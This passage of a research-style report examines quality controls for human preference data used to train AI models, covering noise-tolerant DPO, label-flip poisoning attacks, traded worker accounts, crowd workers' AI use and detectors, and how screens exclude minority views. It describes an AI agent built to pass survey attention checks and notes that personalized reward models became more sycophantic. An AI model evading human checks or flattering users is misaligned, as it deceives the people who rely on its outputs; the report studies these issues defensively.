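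In practice, nobody knows the flip rate exactly. The method from Wang and colleagues needs only an upper estimate. Labels that strongly contradict the model, which have the most influence in ordinary training, are often wrong. Their version nearly ignores them and concentrates on pairs the model finds hard to separate. It did better in every case they tested:

| Model and task | Ordinary DPO, original labels | Ordinary DPO, 40% flipped | Noise-tolerant DPO, original labels | Noise-tolerant DPO, 40% flipped |
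|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, conversations | 85.4% | 69.8% | 90.8% | 85.6% |
| Llama, summaries | 72.2% | 56.1% | 86.3% | 77.2% |
| Qwen, conversations | 75.4% | 58.2% | 83.4% | 73.0% |
| Qwen, summaries | 73.9% | 54.5% | 84.6% | 71.3% |

The improvement on the original labels may mean that those labels already contained many errors, or that the method is a better way to train. The method also assumes that one answer in each pair is definitely better. Suppose nobody makes a mistake and 70% of people honestly prefer A. A developer who assumes a flip rate of 20% will compute a preference of 83%, and one who assumes 30% will compute 100%, which treats every honest preference for B as an error.

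Other methods estimate the reliability of each label during training. *PLC-DPO* (2026) estimates whether each pair is correctly labelled, flipped or a tie, and did better than competing methods when 5% to 30% of labels were flipped. In simulations, *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) found nearly all the flipped labels on clear-cut pairs, but no method could correct flipped labels on close pairs.

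Shared errors are harder to correct. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* simulated errors tied to an irrelevant feature, and its method reduced the error in the direction of the learned preference only from 0.591 to 0.566. However, *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) reports that its method learned more accurate rewards than other noise-tolerant methods when the errors favoured shorter answers.

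Yeh and Li's results also let us directly compare removing labels with changing the training method. On uncleaned data, the corrected DPO of Ray Chowdhury and colleagues scored lower than ordinary DPO on all four datasets, and removing flagged comparisons improved both. Wang and colleagues tuned the settings of each method and found that corrected DPO did better than ordinary DPO, even when no extra labels had been flipped. Removing suspect comparisons therefore looks like the safer choice for a developer who can't tune carefully.

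### Deliberately false feedback

A worker who deliberately picks the worse answer, as one contractor did, does twice as much damage per label as someone who clicks at random, because all of their labels are wrong instead of about half. If workers like this contractor supply 5% of the labels, the effect is the same as if random clickers supplied 10%.

This assumes they spread their false labels evenly, but someone who wants to change a particular model behavior can choose which comparisons to falsify. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) describes two results that seem to conflict. One analysis proved that a person who can only add false comparisons may need many of them. A later study misled training by flipping the labels of a small, carefully selected subset. There is therefore no single percentage of false labels below which a dataset is safe.

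Tracing labels to workers helps because one false label can look like an honest mistake, while several hundred from the same account may show a pattern. Once the requester finds the pattern, she can review everything that account submitted, remove the false labels and retrain the model. If the labels have no worker IDs, as in the published version of Anthropic's conversations, she has to search the whole dataset.

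With IDs, she can also limit how much any one person contributes on each topic. A worker who supplies 1% of all labels could supply half of those on a rare topic, and a limit on each worker's overall total wouldn't prevent that.

### Unreliable votes in public rankings

Chatbot Arena, a public website, ranks AI models by asking visitors to compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Visitors don't have to pass a test, and they have little reason to read carefully. *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (Zhao, Rush and Goyal, 2024) showed that if 10% of votes are poor, a model can move up to five places in the ranking, whether those votes come from visitors who don't care or from people trying to promote a particular model.

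With enough votes, careless voting that affected every model equally would leave their ranking unchanged, but careless voting that affects some models more than others can change it. Suppose one model truly wins 60% of its comparisons, but a tenth of the votes in those comparisons are random. Its recorded win rate falls to 59%, so a rival that truly wins 59.5% against the same opponents can overtake it if the rival's voters are more careful.

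Deliberate manipulation can have a much larger effect per vote. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) describes earlier work in which a few hundred manipulated votes, out of 1.7 million, significantly changed the top of the ranking. In its own experiments, removing as little as 0.003% of the votes changed the top rankings. The researchers looked for the votes whose removal would matter most, so losing the same number at random would rarely have this effect. Rankings for vision, web design and search were similarly fragile. In these rankings, a lead of one place is weak evidence that people prefer the higher-ranked model.

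## Can lists keep out shared accounts and AI-written answers?

When someone opens a task, the platform checks that the account is on the allow list, but this doesn't show who is using the account. If an account changes hands, or one person holds several, every list, tag and role rule described so far can fail even when the software applies it correctly.

Suppose Amara, who scored 92 on the tax test, rents her account to a man who has never taken the test. He gets her score and her place on the allow list. Ben, whom the requester blocked for answering every comparison in four seconds, comes back with a second account that has no exclusion tag. Dmitri is not allowed to check his own answers, so he borrows a colleague's login to approve them.

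Duplicate accounts also undermine majority votes. If the platform picks three of 100 accounts at random to judge each pair, someone who controls 20 of them will cast at least two of the three votes on about 10% of pairs. Someone who controls 40 will do so on about 35%.

### The trade in accounts

Business Insider's *AI training is booming* reports that at least 100 Facebook groups offered accounts for AI training work, some real and some fake. Meta, which owns Facebook, removed about 40 for breaking its rules. Sellers also use WhatsApp and Telegram.

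*Scams and Shadow Workers*, an investigation by the non-profit AlgorithmWatch, explains why people want these accounts. Scale AI's platform Outlier pays workers according to the country they sign up from, so a European or North American account can earn much more than a Kenyan one for the same work. Some people buy an account outright. In other cases the owner keeps the account, hires a "tasker" abroad to do the work, and splits the pay. The groups also traded accounts at Prolific and at CrowdGen, another data-work platform.

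AlgorithmWatch's reporters posed as a resident of Spain, and a man with a Kenyan phone number soon asked to open an Outlier account in that person's name. He said he prepared ten such accounts a day. The reporters stopped when Outlier asked for photo ID. Under another alias, they advertised for taskers and offered 40% of an account's earnings. One man who replied said the owner of a Canadian account gave him 50%. Another said he ran a team of taskers and that Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts.

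These claims come from the traders themselves, some of whom are swindlers. When the reporters tried to buy an account, they paid $100 in two instalments, and the seller then demanded another $50 without handing over a login. An advertisement is therefore weak evidence that a working account exists, and nobody has measured how much data work is done through such accounts.

A tasker's work may be good. The man with the Canadian account said he was experienced in mathematics and chemistry, and if so, he would pass gold items in those subjects. That may be enough for a requester who needs correct solutions to chemistry problems, but it won't satisfy one who is collecting Canadians' preferences, or who promised a customer that only people she had vetted would see the customer's confidential material.

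### Scale AI's work for Google

The business magazine Inc. obtained internal documents about "Bulba Experts", a Scale AI programme that helped train Google's AI systems. Landymore's *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into* summarises Inc.'s account, which covers March 2023 to April 2024.

The work often called for advanced degrees, but a former manager who reviewed submissions told Inc. that nobody verified the degrees. The documents describe contributors sending in "spam", which included gibberish, false information and reasoning written by GPT. Once, the manager said, the team that assigned workers sent over 800 spammers, who filled all the tasks with spam. According to former contractors, many spammers were paid because supervisors couldn't catch them all. Some of those Scale removed came back by hiding their location.

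Scale also excluded people by country. Memos and guidelines called for refusing or removing contributors from places including Egypt, Pakistan, Kenya and Venezuela. In March 2024 its subsidiary Remotasks cut off workers in Nigeria, Kenya and Pakistan, as the journalist Jon Gold reported, citing the news site Rest of World.

A country exclusion is a crude block list. It shuts out every honest worker in the country and stops dishonest ones only if the platform knows where they really are. It may also have increased the trade in accounts. All the taskers who answered AlgorithmWatch's advertisement were from Kenya, which AlgorithmWatch suggests is because Remotasks once operated there on a large scale. When Remotasks left, many experienced workers lost their legitimate way of getting the work.

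In a statement quoted by ArnoldIT's *AI Management* (2025), Scale spokesperson Joe Osborne called Inc.'s story full of inaccuracies and said the documents showed "clear safeguards in place to detect and remove spam" before delivery to customers. Both accounts could be largely true, because Inc.'s evidence is mostly about what contributors submitted and Scale's denial is about what Google received. Without a count of the spam that got past the reviewers, outsiders can't tell how much ended up in Google's training data.

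### Identity, device and location checks

Identity verification ties an account to a real person, at least when the account is opened. On Prolific, new participants record a live video selfie, which Entrust's software matches to a government document. Prolific's *Methodological Justification Pack* reports that under 0.1% of fraudulent identities pass this check.

This protects well against invented people and makes it much harder for someone like Ben to return under a new name. Prolific also invites only 13% of the people on its waiting list, and 55% of those pass its entry checks, so about 7% get in. But Prolific says the 0.1% isn't a fraud rate for the whole platform. It doesn't cover a Spanish resident who shows his own genuine document and then lets a stranger do the work.

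For that reason, a platform has to check again later. Prolific asks participants for new selfies at unannounced times, which should catch someone who bought an account and is no longer in touch with the seller. Re-checks probably do less against renting, because an owner who takes a share of the wages has a reason to help the renter pass. Prolific does not report how many rented accounts the re-checks uncover.

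Platforms also compare the worker's internet connection with the country on the account, and look for accounts that share a device or network. These signals can reveal one person behind many accounts even when each account has a different name and a valid document. The 40 blocked accounts suggest that Outlier can find some large operations, although the man who ran them didn't know how they had been detected. Outlier told AlgorithmWatch that it verifies every contributor's identity and monitors behaviour in real time, but it gave no error rates, and Prolific's pack gives none for its location and duplicate-account checks. Such checks must sometimes wrongly flag honest people, since two flatmates who share a connection can look like one person with two accounts.

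Location checks on Mechanical Turk evidently missed many people. *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes studies that Leib Litman, a co-founder of CloudResearch, and his team ran between 2018 and 2023. The team took workers with a history of poor data and showed them pictures of things that have different names in American and Indian English, such as eggplant (brinjal in India). The workers gave the Indian name 96% of the time. The team then invited workers whose answers looked automated to video interviews, and met people abroad who spoke little or no English.

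An interview like this confirms whether a worker is a real person who can understand the task. But it is too expensive to repeat before every session, and it won't show whether the worker later asks a chatbot for the answers.

### How many workers use AI?

*Detecting the corruption of online questionnaires by artificial intelligence* explains that asking participants to justify their choices was best practice for screening out bots until recently, because bots could tick boxes but, unlike today's chatbots, couldn't write a convincing reason.

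The best-known early estimate of AI use among crowd workers comes from Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*. Around 1 June 2023, they paid 44 Mechanical Turk workers to summarise abstracts of medical papers and collected 46 summaries. They trained a classifier on older human summaries and on ChatGPT's summaries of the same abstracts, and it was right 99% of the time in tests. By the classifier's estimates, 21 of the 46 summaries (46%) were more likely than not to be AI-written, and 15 (33%) were at least 98% likely to be.

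The often-quoted range of 33–46% therefore runs between the estimates at two cutoffs. With statistical uncertainty included, the range across both cutoffs is 20–61%. The task was also tedious for people and easy for ChatGPT, so the estimate is a poor guide to how many workers would use AI to choose the better of two answers.

Several weeks later, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, repeated the task with 168 people on Prolific and estimated that about a third used AI. They then tested ways to discourage AI use on another 720 people. Estimated use was 27.6% with no restrictions and 15.9% when they asked people directly not to use AI and showed the abstract as an image. Asking workers afterwards could not replace detection, because only 11 of the 31 whose submissions bore nearly unmistakable signs of AI admitted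 using it.

The AI summaries kept 40% of the abstracts' essential keywords, compared with 31% for human summaries, so a requester who selected workers by that score would have favoured those who used AI. But the AI summaries also resembled each other much more, which matters to anyone who wants to know how different people write. Among the human-written summaries, those from workers who had been asked not to use AI kept fewer of the keywords.

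More recent figures for Prolific are hard to reconcile:

- In a survey of about 800 participants described by the Stanford Graduate School of Business, nearly a third said they had used AI for some of their open-ended answers. Fewer than 10% did so very often.
- Rilla, Werner and colleagues (2026), in *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research*, found that 45% of participants in a pilot study copied or pasted on a page with an open-ended question. One answer included the phrase "I don't experience confusion in the same way humans do".
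- Prolific's internal audits put AI-assisted answers below 1%.

People who have used AI at some point may not have used it this week, and people copy text for innocent reasons. An audit, on the other hand, can count only what the auditors recognise, and Prolific has a commercial interest in a low number. A requester who needs the rate for her own task will have to measure it on that task.

### Software that answers by itself

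A worker can also hand over the whole task to an AI agent, a program that reads the pages and fills in the answers. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built one that passed 99.8% of 6,000 trials of standard attention checks. It also kept its answers consistent with an invented age, income and education. Attention checks assume that only someone who is reading carefully will answer correctly, but a correct answer no longer shows that the worker is human.

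Westwood tested the agent on his own survey. In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) object that passing a survey is much easier than joining an identity-checked panel, building a credible history there and going undetected for months. One of them works for Prolific and another used to advise it, but the distinction is sound. It is less reassuring if someone can buy or rent an account that a real person has already verified, because the agent can then skip enrolment and has only the later monitoring to get past. Westwood worries about people who sell accounts overseas and may have sophisticated tools.

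Two studies have since looked for AI agents in real samples. Gordon, a researcher at Prolific, and his colleagues flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 survey companies as probably not human, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026). On Mechanical Turk, they flagged about 16% of 400 responses. In an earlier trial, their detector caught all 125 surveys that AI systems completed and wrongly flagged none of the 124 that humans completed. With samples that small, the true rate of either error could be as high as about 2.4%, so nearly all the flags outside Mechanical Turk could be false alarms.

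Gordon thinks even the Mechanical Turk responses came mainly from old-fashioned scripts, because the responses were poor, whereas the chatbots he tested outperformed people. Westwood points out that Prolific paid for the study and hasn't let outside researchers examine the detector.

Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) ran the other study, *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, and have made their data public. They also watched 211 people take the survey in person to learn how often humans fail each test. Only five of the 12 tests worked well. Some of the others caught hardly any agents, and the rest failed more than 16% of the humans. A researcher who used those last tests without a human comparison would have mistaken many humans for agents.

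The table shows the share of respondents who failed at least one of the five good tests.

| Source | Respondents | Failed at least one test |
|---|---|---|
| Humans tested in person | 211 | 2.4% |
| Prolific | 200 | 6.0% |
| Verasight | 105 | 8.6% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 205 | 10.8% |
| Cint Theorem | 76 | 11.8% |
| Clickworker | 105 | 14.3% |
| Qualtrics panel | 102 | 19.6% |
| Mechanical Turk | 100 | 41.0% |

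Prolific's figure isn't significantly different from that of the verified humans. The higher figures may include people who looked up or pasted in answers, so they aren't a count of agents. The flagged responses also changed the results. When asked how ethical it is to use AI to complete surveys, the Mechanical Turk sample gave an average rating of 2.33, compared with 0.86 for the verified humans. Without the flagged responses, the Mechanical Turk average fell to 1.22, which was no longer significantly different from the verified humans' average.

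The tests caught every agent that worked entirely alone, except one whose designer knew all the tests in advance. That agent took 22.5 minutes and cost $6.23 per survey, while participants earned $1, so Zhang and colleagues conclude that nobody could make money this way. But the agent cost less than $17 an hour, and Mercor has advertised copywriting from $45 an hour. Such an agent might therefore be profitable in expert data work, although its designer would first have to learn how each project checks its workers.

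The most effective of the five tests looked at how people type, and by itself it flagged 37% of the Mechanical Turk sample. It can't help with preference comparisons that workers make only by clicking, unless the requester also asks for written explanations.

### Detectors and human reviewers

Prolific offers requesters a check that looks for signs of AI use in written answers, such as pasting and switching between browser tabs. In Prolific's tests, the whole system, which also looks for bots, caught 78.9% of AI responses and wrongly flagged 0.6% of genuine ones. Prolific says a flag is correct 98.7% of the time, but that figure depends on how common AI use is. The system's overall accuracy of 88.4% is possible only if AI was involved in about half of the test responses. The table applies the same error rates to 10,000 responses with less AI use.

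| Share of responses involving AI | AI responses caught | Genuine responses flagged | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2,367 of 3,000 | 42 of 7,000 | 98% |
| 10% | 789 of 1,000 | 54 of 9,000 | 94% |
| 1% | 79 of 100 | 59 of 9,900 | 57% |

If Prolific is right that fewer than 1% of answers are AI-assisted, more than two in five flags would be mistaken. A requester should then treat a flag as a reason to check the worker's other answers.

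Detectors that judge only the finished text have a worse reputation. In 2023 Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West gave the commercial detector GPTZero ten summaries by ChatGPT, and it detected six. Scale's supervisors were told to run submissions through a similar tool, ZeroGPT. By September 2026, however, contractors who reviewed other people's work on OpenAI projects were forbidden to use GPTZero or any other detector. Cox (2026) quotes the internal document's reason, "They are not reliable," in the 404 Media article *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*.

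These reviewers have to rely on their own judgment. They look for suspicious wording and punctuation and for work that arrives too quickly. According to the document, they should weigh the overall pattern instead of a single clue. They may not use AI themselves, even to correct their grammar. They also may not tell a worker why they suspect AI, since that would make AI use easier to hide, but withholding the reason also makes it harder for a worker to answer a mistaken accusation.

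Such reviews lead to removals. One contractor told Cox that AI use was "pretty much the one thing that will get you kicked off ASAP", and that "tons" of people in a group of thousands had been caught. Another admitted using AI and shared what they presented as a termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of their work. Two of the contractors worked for Mercor, which says that its contracts prohibit AI use and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has used AI.

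Nobody has published an error rate for these reviewers. *Increasing Rigor in Online Health Surveys Through the Reduction of Fraudulent Data* cites a study in which AI-written texts were recognised only 40.45% of the time. A reviewer with that recognition rate, judging each text independently, would suspect at least one of five AI-written texts about 92% of the time. But if the same reviewer also suspected 5% of genuine texts, an honest worker who submitted five would have a 23% chance of being suspected at least once. This is a good reason to require several suspicious answers before removing anyone.

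### AI help that leaves no text

A worker who asks a chatbot which of two answers is better and clicks on the one it picks leaves no writing to examine, but can still affect the data a lot. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) reports an experiment in which 410 annotators labelled texts, some of them with an AI model's suggestions on the screen. The suggestions didn't make annotators faster, but those who saw them felt more confident and often adopted the suggested label, so the labels as a whole moved towards the model's. When the researchers used those labels to grade AI models, some scores rose by as much as 0.56 on a scale from 0 to 1.

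Those annotators saw the suggestions openly, but there is little reason to think that workers who secretly consult a chatbot would be less influenced by its advice. A requester who thinks she is collecting human preferences may then be training her model on preferences that came from another model.

Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, propose a test that needs only the workers' choices. The requester has an AI model label the same items, then checks whether two workers agree more than their shared agreement with the AI would explain. Suppose the AI prefers the first answer in each of 100 pairs, and two careful workers each prefer the second in 30 of them. If their choices were independent, they would both prefer it in about nine pairs, but they both prefer it in 20 because they notice the same flaws. Two other workers each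 copy the AI on 40 randomly picked pairs and flip a coin on the other 60. Each also chooses the second answer about 30 times, but they both choose it in only about nine pairs.

The method worked on real datasets in which some workers made little effort. But it needs several people to judge the same items, and the requester's AI labels have to resemble those the workers are copying. It also can't distinguish a copier from a careful person who happens to agree with the AI on everything.

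The identity and AI checks would not stop a verified person who does the work without AI but sabotages it. Cox also interviewed a contractor who had trained models for several AI companies and said they either chose responses at random or deliberately picked the worst one. The contractor felt guilty about doing this kind of work and wasn't sure the sabotage made much difference, because hundreds of other people were rating too. Gold items are the better defence against such sabotage. If workers couldn't tell which items were the test, someone who picked the worse answer half the time and guessed the rest would get only about a quarter of two-way gold items right, and would almost never pass a test that required eight out of ten.

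## Whose judgments do the controls leave out?

Gold items can catch a saboteur because his answers don't match the requester's. But someone who reads both responses carefully and honestly disagrees with her gets the same mark. Critics of screening build an argument on this:

1. Many screens score workers by how often they match an answer key.
2. The people who write the key have views of their own, which end up in it.
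3. On contested questions, such as whether a joke is offensive, a person can disagree with the key without making a mistake.

If all of this is true, a screen can remove opinions along with errors. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026), a review of 346 papers, goes further and argues, too strongly, that high agreement scores require requesters to eliminate people or labels that diverge. Clearer instructions can also raise agreement. The review also reports that workers who fear losing pay guess what the requester wants to hear. If so, a screen can also distort the answers of the people it admits.

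### What a pass mark does to a minority view

Suppose a test asks whether each of ten chatbot replies is offensive, and the pass mark is eight. A fifth of the applicants belong to a group whose members match the answer key on 60% of items, while everyone else matches it on 90%. By the earlier pass-mark formula, 17% of the group will pass, compared with 93% of the others.

| | Applicants | Pass | Share of those admitted |
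|---|---|---|---|
| The group | 200 | 33 | 4% |
| Everyone else | 800 | 744 | 96% |

This looks like a success to the requester because the average match with her key rises from 84% among applicants to 89% among those admitted. A longer test with a pass mark of 16 out of 20, which was better at keeping out weak workers, reduces the group's share further, to about 1%.

The size of the gap matters a lot, though. If the group matched the key on 85% of items, it would still make up 18% of those admitted to the ten-item test.

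### How far people disagree

Experts and ordinary raters can disagree often. In *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023), 123 people in the United States rated the same 350 conversations, in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies. The label from in-house safety experts differed from the crowd's majority on 34% of conversations. In 30%, the experts said "unsafe" and the crowd said "safe", and in 4% the reverse was true.

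If a requester tested workers on ten of these conversations, chosen at random, and graded them against the experts' labels, a worker who always gave the majority's answer would have only a 28% chance of getting eight right. The experts may well have noticed dangers that the crowd missed. But if the requester wanted to know what the public considers unsafe, she would be rejecting workers for giving answers that reflect the public's view.

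Differences between demographic groups are usually much smaller. Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025), in *Whose View of Safety?*, recruited raters from 30 combinations of age, gender and ethnicity to judge 1,000 AI-generated images, favouring images that had divided earlier raters. The probability that a Black rater gave a higher harm score than a white rater was 0.57, where 0.5 means no difference. It was 0.55 for women compared with men and 0.503 for the youngest raters compared with the oldest.

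Small differences can still be real. Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023), in *GRASP*, propose a simple index to check:

group association = agreement within the group / agreement between the group and everyone else

A value of 1 means that a group's members agree with outsiders as much as with each other. Random clicking shouldn't raise it, since random clickers don't agree more with people of their own age or ethnicity. In Rastogi's data the index was 1.12 for Black raters and 1.39 for Black raters aged 18 to 27, but close to 1 for most groups. So at least some of the disagreement reflects shared views, and combinations of traits can matter more than each trait alone.

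Most of the disagreement, however, is within groups. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate chatbot replies to prompts about gender. Men rated the replies 18% less toxic than women did, and conservatives rated them 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did. These figures come from a regression on a five-point scale, so they probably describe the odds of a higher rating, not the rating itself. But agreement about toxicity within each group was low, with Krippendorff's alpha ranging from 0.33 among conservatives to 0.44 among Black raters.

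People's politics and ethnicity are therefore fairly weak predictors of how they will rate a particular reply. A group whose answers differ from the key as much as those in the worked example is more likely to share an opinion than a demographic trait. Its exclusion is hard to notice, because a requester who counts the men and women she has admitted may see nothing wrong.

Views also vary between countries. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) had 1,500 people, born in 75 countries, talk to 21 AI models and rate their replies. One Llama model ranked seven places lower among participants in Asia than it did overall, and a Mistral model ranked seven places higher among those in Africa. Random samples of 100 people also produced quite different rankings, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

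Some people never get to take a test because country exclusions like Scale AI's shut them out or because the tasks need a desktop computer. Munir and colleagues report that about 60% of potential contributors in emerging economies have only a smartphone. PRISM included only English speakers.

### What the judgments are for

Whether a screen should remove people who disagree depends on why the requester wants their judgments. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) distinguishes three possible reasons. Annotators may extend the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time to decide. They may provide evidence, either about facts or about what a community thinks. Or they may have some authority to decide how the system should behave, because they represent the people it affects.

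| What annotators provide | Whom to admit | Checks that fit | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension of the designers' judgment | People who tend to answer as the designers would | Match with the designers' answers, agreement between workers | Should the chatbot sound excited or neutral? |
| Evidence about facts | People with relevant expertise | Agreement between workers | Is this medication dose correct? |
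| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | Neither of these | Is it offensive to repeat offensive words from a song? |
| Authority | A random, representative group | Neither of these | Should the chatbot say who won the 2020 US election, or refuse to answer? |

If annotators are there to apply the designers' judgment, removing those who disagree is reasonable, since the designers could overrule them anyway. It is also reasonable to check judgments about medication doses against an answer key that pharmacists have verified, and someone who repeatedly gets those answers wrong should not be judging doses. But a requester who wants to learn a community's views defeats that purpose if she removes people who disagree with her.

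Authority is the hardest to establish. Coyne doesn't think a lone annotator has any, but a randomly chosen, representative group might, much as a jury does, if the developer agrees to be guided by it. An online panel falls short of this. Kirk and colleagues matched their American and British samples to the census on age, gender and ethnicity, but all the participants had signed up to do paid studies on Prolific. Such a panel can tell a developer a lot about public opinion, but it has only a weak claim to decide on the public's behalf.

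Coyne places InstructGPT under extension, because OpenAI's researchers said they were aligning the model to their own preferences and chose labelers who agreed with them. The researchers also asked candidates which groups' sensitive speech they could identify, and Coyne sees a conflict here because the question treats labelers as a source of independent evidence. That seems harsh, since designers may want the model to avoid whatever a given group finds offensive, and then need people who can recognise it. Coyne allows for such cases elsewhere in his argument.

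His warning about public claims is more persuasive. If a developer selects people because they agree with its staff and then presents their choices as the public's, it appears to share responsibility for decisions that are still its own.

A single preference comparison can raise all of these questions, since one answer may have the better tone while the other gives the correct dose. Coyne recommends splitting annotation into separate questions, each with its own annotators and checks, and accepts that this costs more and that the developer must decide how much each question counts.

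### Do filters remove views in practice?

*Balancing Quality and Variation* tested this on two datasets in which researchers had already identified spammers using other signals, such as speed and attention checks. DICES had 19 spammers among 123 raters, and a survey of Mechanical Turk workers' opinions about their work had 40 among 207. The experiment scored people by their agreement with others, by MACE and by a third method called CrowdTruth, then removed those with the lowest scores.

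Removing people sorts spammers from genuine raters better than keeping everyone only if more than half of those removed are spammers. On the Mechanical Turk survey, no method did better than keeping everyone at any cutoff. On DICES, the agreement score and MACE did better only when they removed fewer than 10% of raters. Once the methods removed more than about 5%, the average labels moved away from those of the genuine raters, and most methods also reduced the variety of answers.

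The methods did badly partly because they are designed to detect spammers who answer at random. Most of the real spammers gave answers that looked like everyone else's, and those who stood out tended to give the same answer every time. Suppose the majority answers "safe" on 70% of conversations. Someone who clicks "safe" every time matches the majority on 70%. If a careful dissenter matches it on only 60%, a filter based on agreement would remove the dissenter first.

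This is the most direct evidence available, but it is limited. Of the 22 datasets the researchers considered, only these two still had the information the study needed, and the original identification of spammers may contain mistakes.

Filters that ignore agreement between raters can also change who is left. For DICES, Aroyo and colleagues removed raters for signs of low-quality work, such as suspicious speed or giving every conversation the same label. They removed 14 of 61 men (23%) but only 5 of 62 women (8%), according to their counts before and after. A gap that large would arise by chance only a few times in a hundred, though it is one of several possible comparisons. They also removed 6 of 29 Black raters and none of 22 Latine raters, but these numbers are too small to conclude much from.

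Surveys outside AI show mixed effects from excluding participants. *Understanding, Trusting, and Applying Scientific Insights to Improve Your Health* excluded 218 people who failed at least two of three attention checks. Those who remained were roughly 11 years older (0.63 standard deviations) and had slightly higher incomes, but the two groups did not differ significantly in gender or education. *The Challenge of Debunking Health Misinformation in Dynamic Social Media Conversations* excluded 21 of 500 people (4%), and putting them back made no material difference to the results, as expected with so few people excluded.

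Outsiders can rarely check whose judgments other projects leave out. *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment* (2025) found demographic information about crowd workers for only eight of the datasets it reviewed. Even a published breakdown may not be enough. Rezaei and colleagues report that 58% of annotators were White in the *EGONORMIA* project, which screened people partly on whether they could pick the best social action. To know whether the screen changed the racial mix, a reader would also need the percentage of White people among those who failed.

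### Keeping dissenters but not spammers

A requester can screen for attention and comprehension alone, as Meta's researchers tried to do for Community Alignment. She can still use disguised gold items if she chooses them carefully. *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations* (2023) took its hidden checks from posts on which all earlier annotators, from every country in the study, had agreed. A careful person with a minority view on contested posts should pass these checks as easily as anyone else, but the checks, like other easy items, mainly test attention.

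Another option is to set quotas, as Rastogi and colleagues did by recruiting 23 to 25 people for each of their 30 groups. They left people who failed attention checks out of the main results but kept their ratings in the dataset, so that others can check the effect of excluding them.

Quotas don't repair a test that selects for opinion, so a requester needs to fix the test before she sets a quota. Suppose half of a minority group matches the answer key on 90% of items and the other half on 30%. In the ten-item test, 93% of the first half would pass, but only about 0.2% of the second. The requester could then fill a fifth of her places with members of the group and still get almost no judgments from members who disagree with her.

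She can also keep the disagreement in the data. Ali and colleagues found that training on every individual rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than training on the majority's rating. Some of that advantage may come from having more data, because there were 5,475 individual ratings but only 1,761 replies to take a majority on.

Some methods model people's preferences separately. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) replaces the single reward model with a collection of them, without sorting annotators into groups beforehand. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested a personalized version on real people. They invited 530 PRISM participants back after two years to compare a generic model with several others, including one trained on everyone's earlier ratings and one also adapted to each person's preferences. Participants preferred both to the generic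 model, but the personalized model was only marginally better than the one trained on pooled ratings.

That result suggests a developer can get most of the benefit by pooling ratings from a varied group. It doesn't show that the variety caused the benefit, because the experiment didn't train a model on as many ratings from a narrower group. Both trained models also became more sycophantic.

Separate modelling can't recover the views of people the requester never admitted, and asking an AI model to imitate them is a poor substitute. When Kirk, Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o imitate each participant, it got the overall ranking of the models roughly right but predicted individual choices far less accurately than was possible given how consistent people's own choices were.

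Finally, a requester can keep her standard and defend it openly. A company has a legitimate interest in how its chatbot speaks, and Coyne points out that following the designers' judgment keeps the company responsible for the results. But outsiders then need to know what the standard is and how closely annotators had to match it, and the largest developers now publish very little about either.

### When a few people supply most of the judgments

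Even a fair test can leave out minority views if the resulting allow list is short. In the worked example, if a requester picks ten of the original applicants at random, there is an 11% chance that none belongs to the minority group. If she picks ten from those who passed, the chance is 64%.

Some projects narrow the list further by favouring people who agree with experts. In *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lodoen and Orchard (2025) describe a project whose researchers relied on a "super group" of annotators chosen this way.

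Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues used the PRISM data to simulate randomly drawn panels of 10, 20, 50 or 100 people choosing their favourite AI model, then checked how well each choice suited a wider population. Smaller panels were more likely to pick a model that other people rated poorly. In the American sample, panels of 100 men served the population less well than mixed panels of 100. Panels of 100 white people did slightly better for the population as a whole but worse for people who weren't white, so an average may not show harm to a minority.

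Larger panels don't eliminate the disagreement. American participants chose the most popular model only 45% of the time when they saw it alongside up to three others.

The length of the list can also be misleading when a few people do most of the work. The sum of squared shares, which earlier gave the chance of a self-check, also shows how many people doing equal amounts would give about as much information about a population's views:

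effective number of people = 1 / (s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²)

In the earlier example, where five of the 40 workers did 80% of the work, the effective number of workers is about eight. Suppose the wider population splits evenly on some question, and each worker is a random member of it who always votes the same way. The measured split would typically be off by about 18 percentage points, compared with about 8 if all 40 had done equal shares of the work. Asking the same people for more judgments would not reduce this error.

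A cap on each person's share limits this problem. *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations* capped each person at 5% of the annotations, which guarantees that the effective number of annotators is at least 20. A cap also means the requester has to recruit more people and turn away experienced workers who are willing to do more.

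## What do these controls cost workers, and what does the law require?

Workers on Mechanical Turk usually had to complete thousands of badly paid tasks before they were eligible for better-paid ones. In *Quantifying and Avoiding Unfair Qualification Labour in Crowdsourcing*, Kummerfeld (2021) tried to work out how long this took.

### Months of low-paid work

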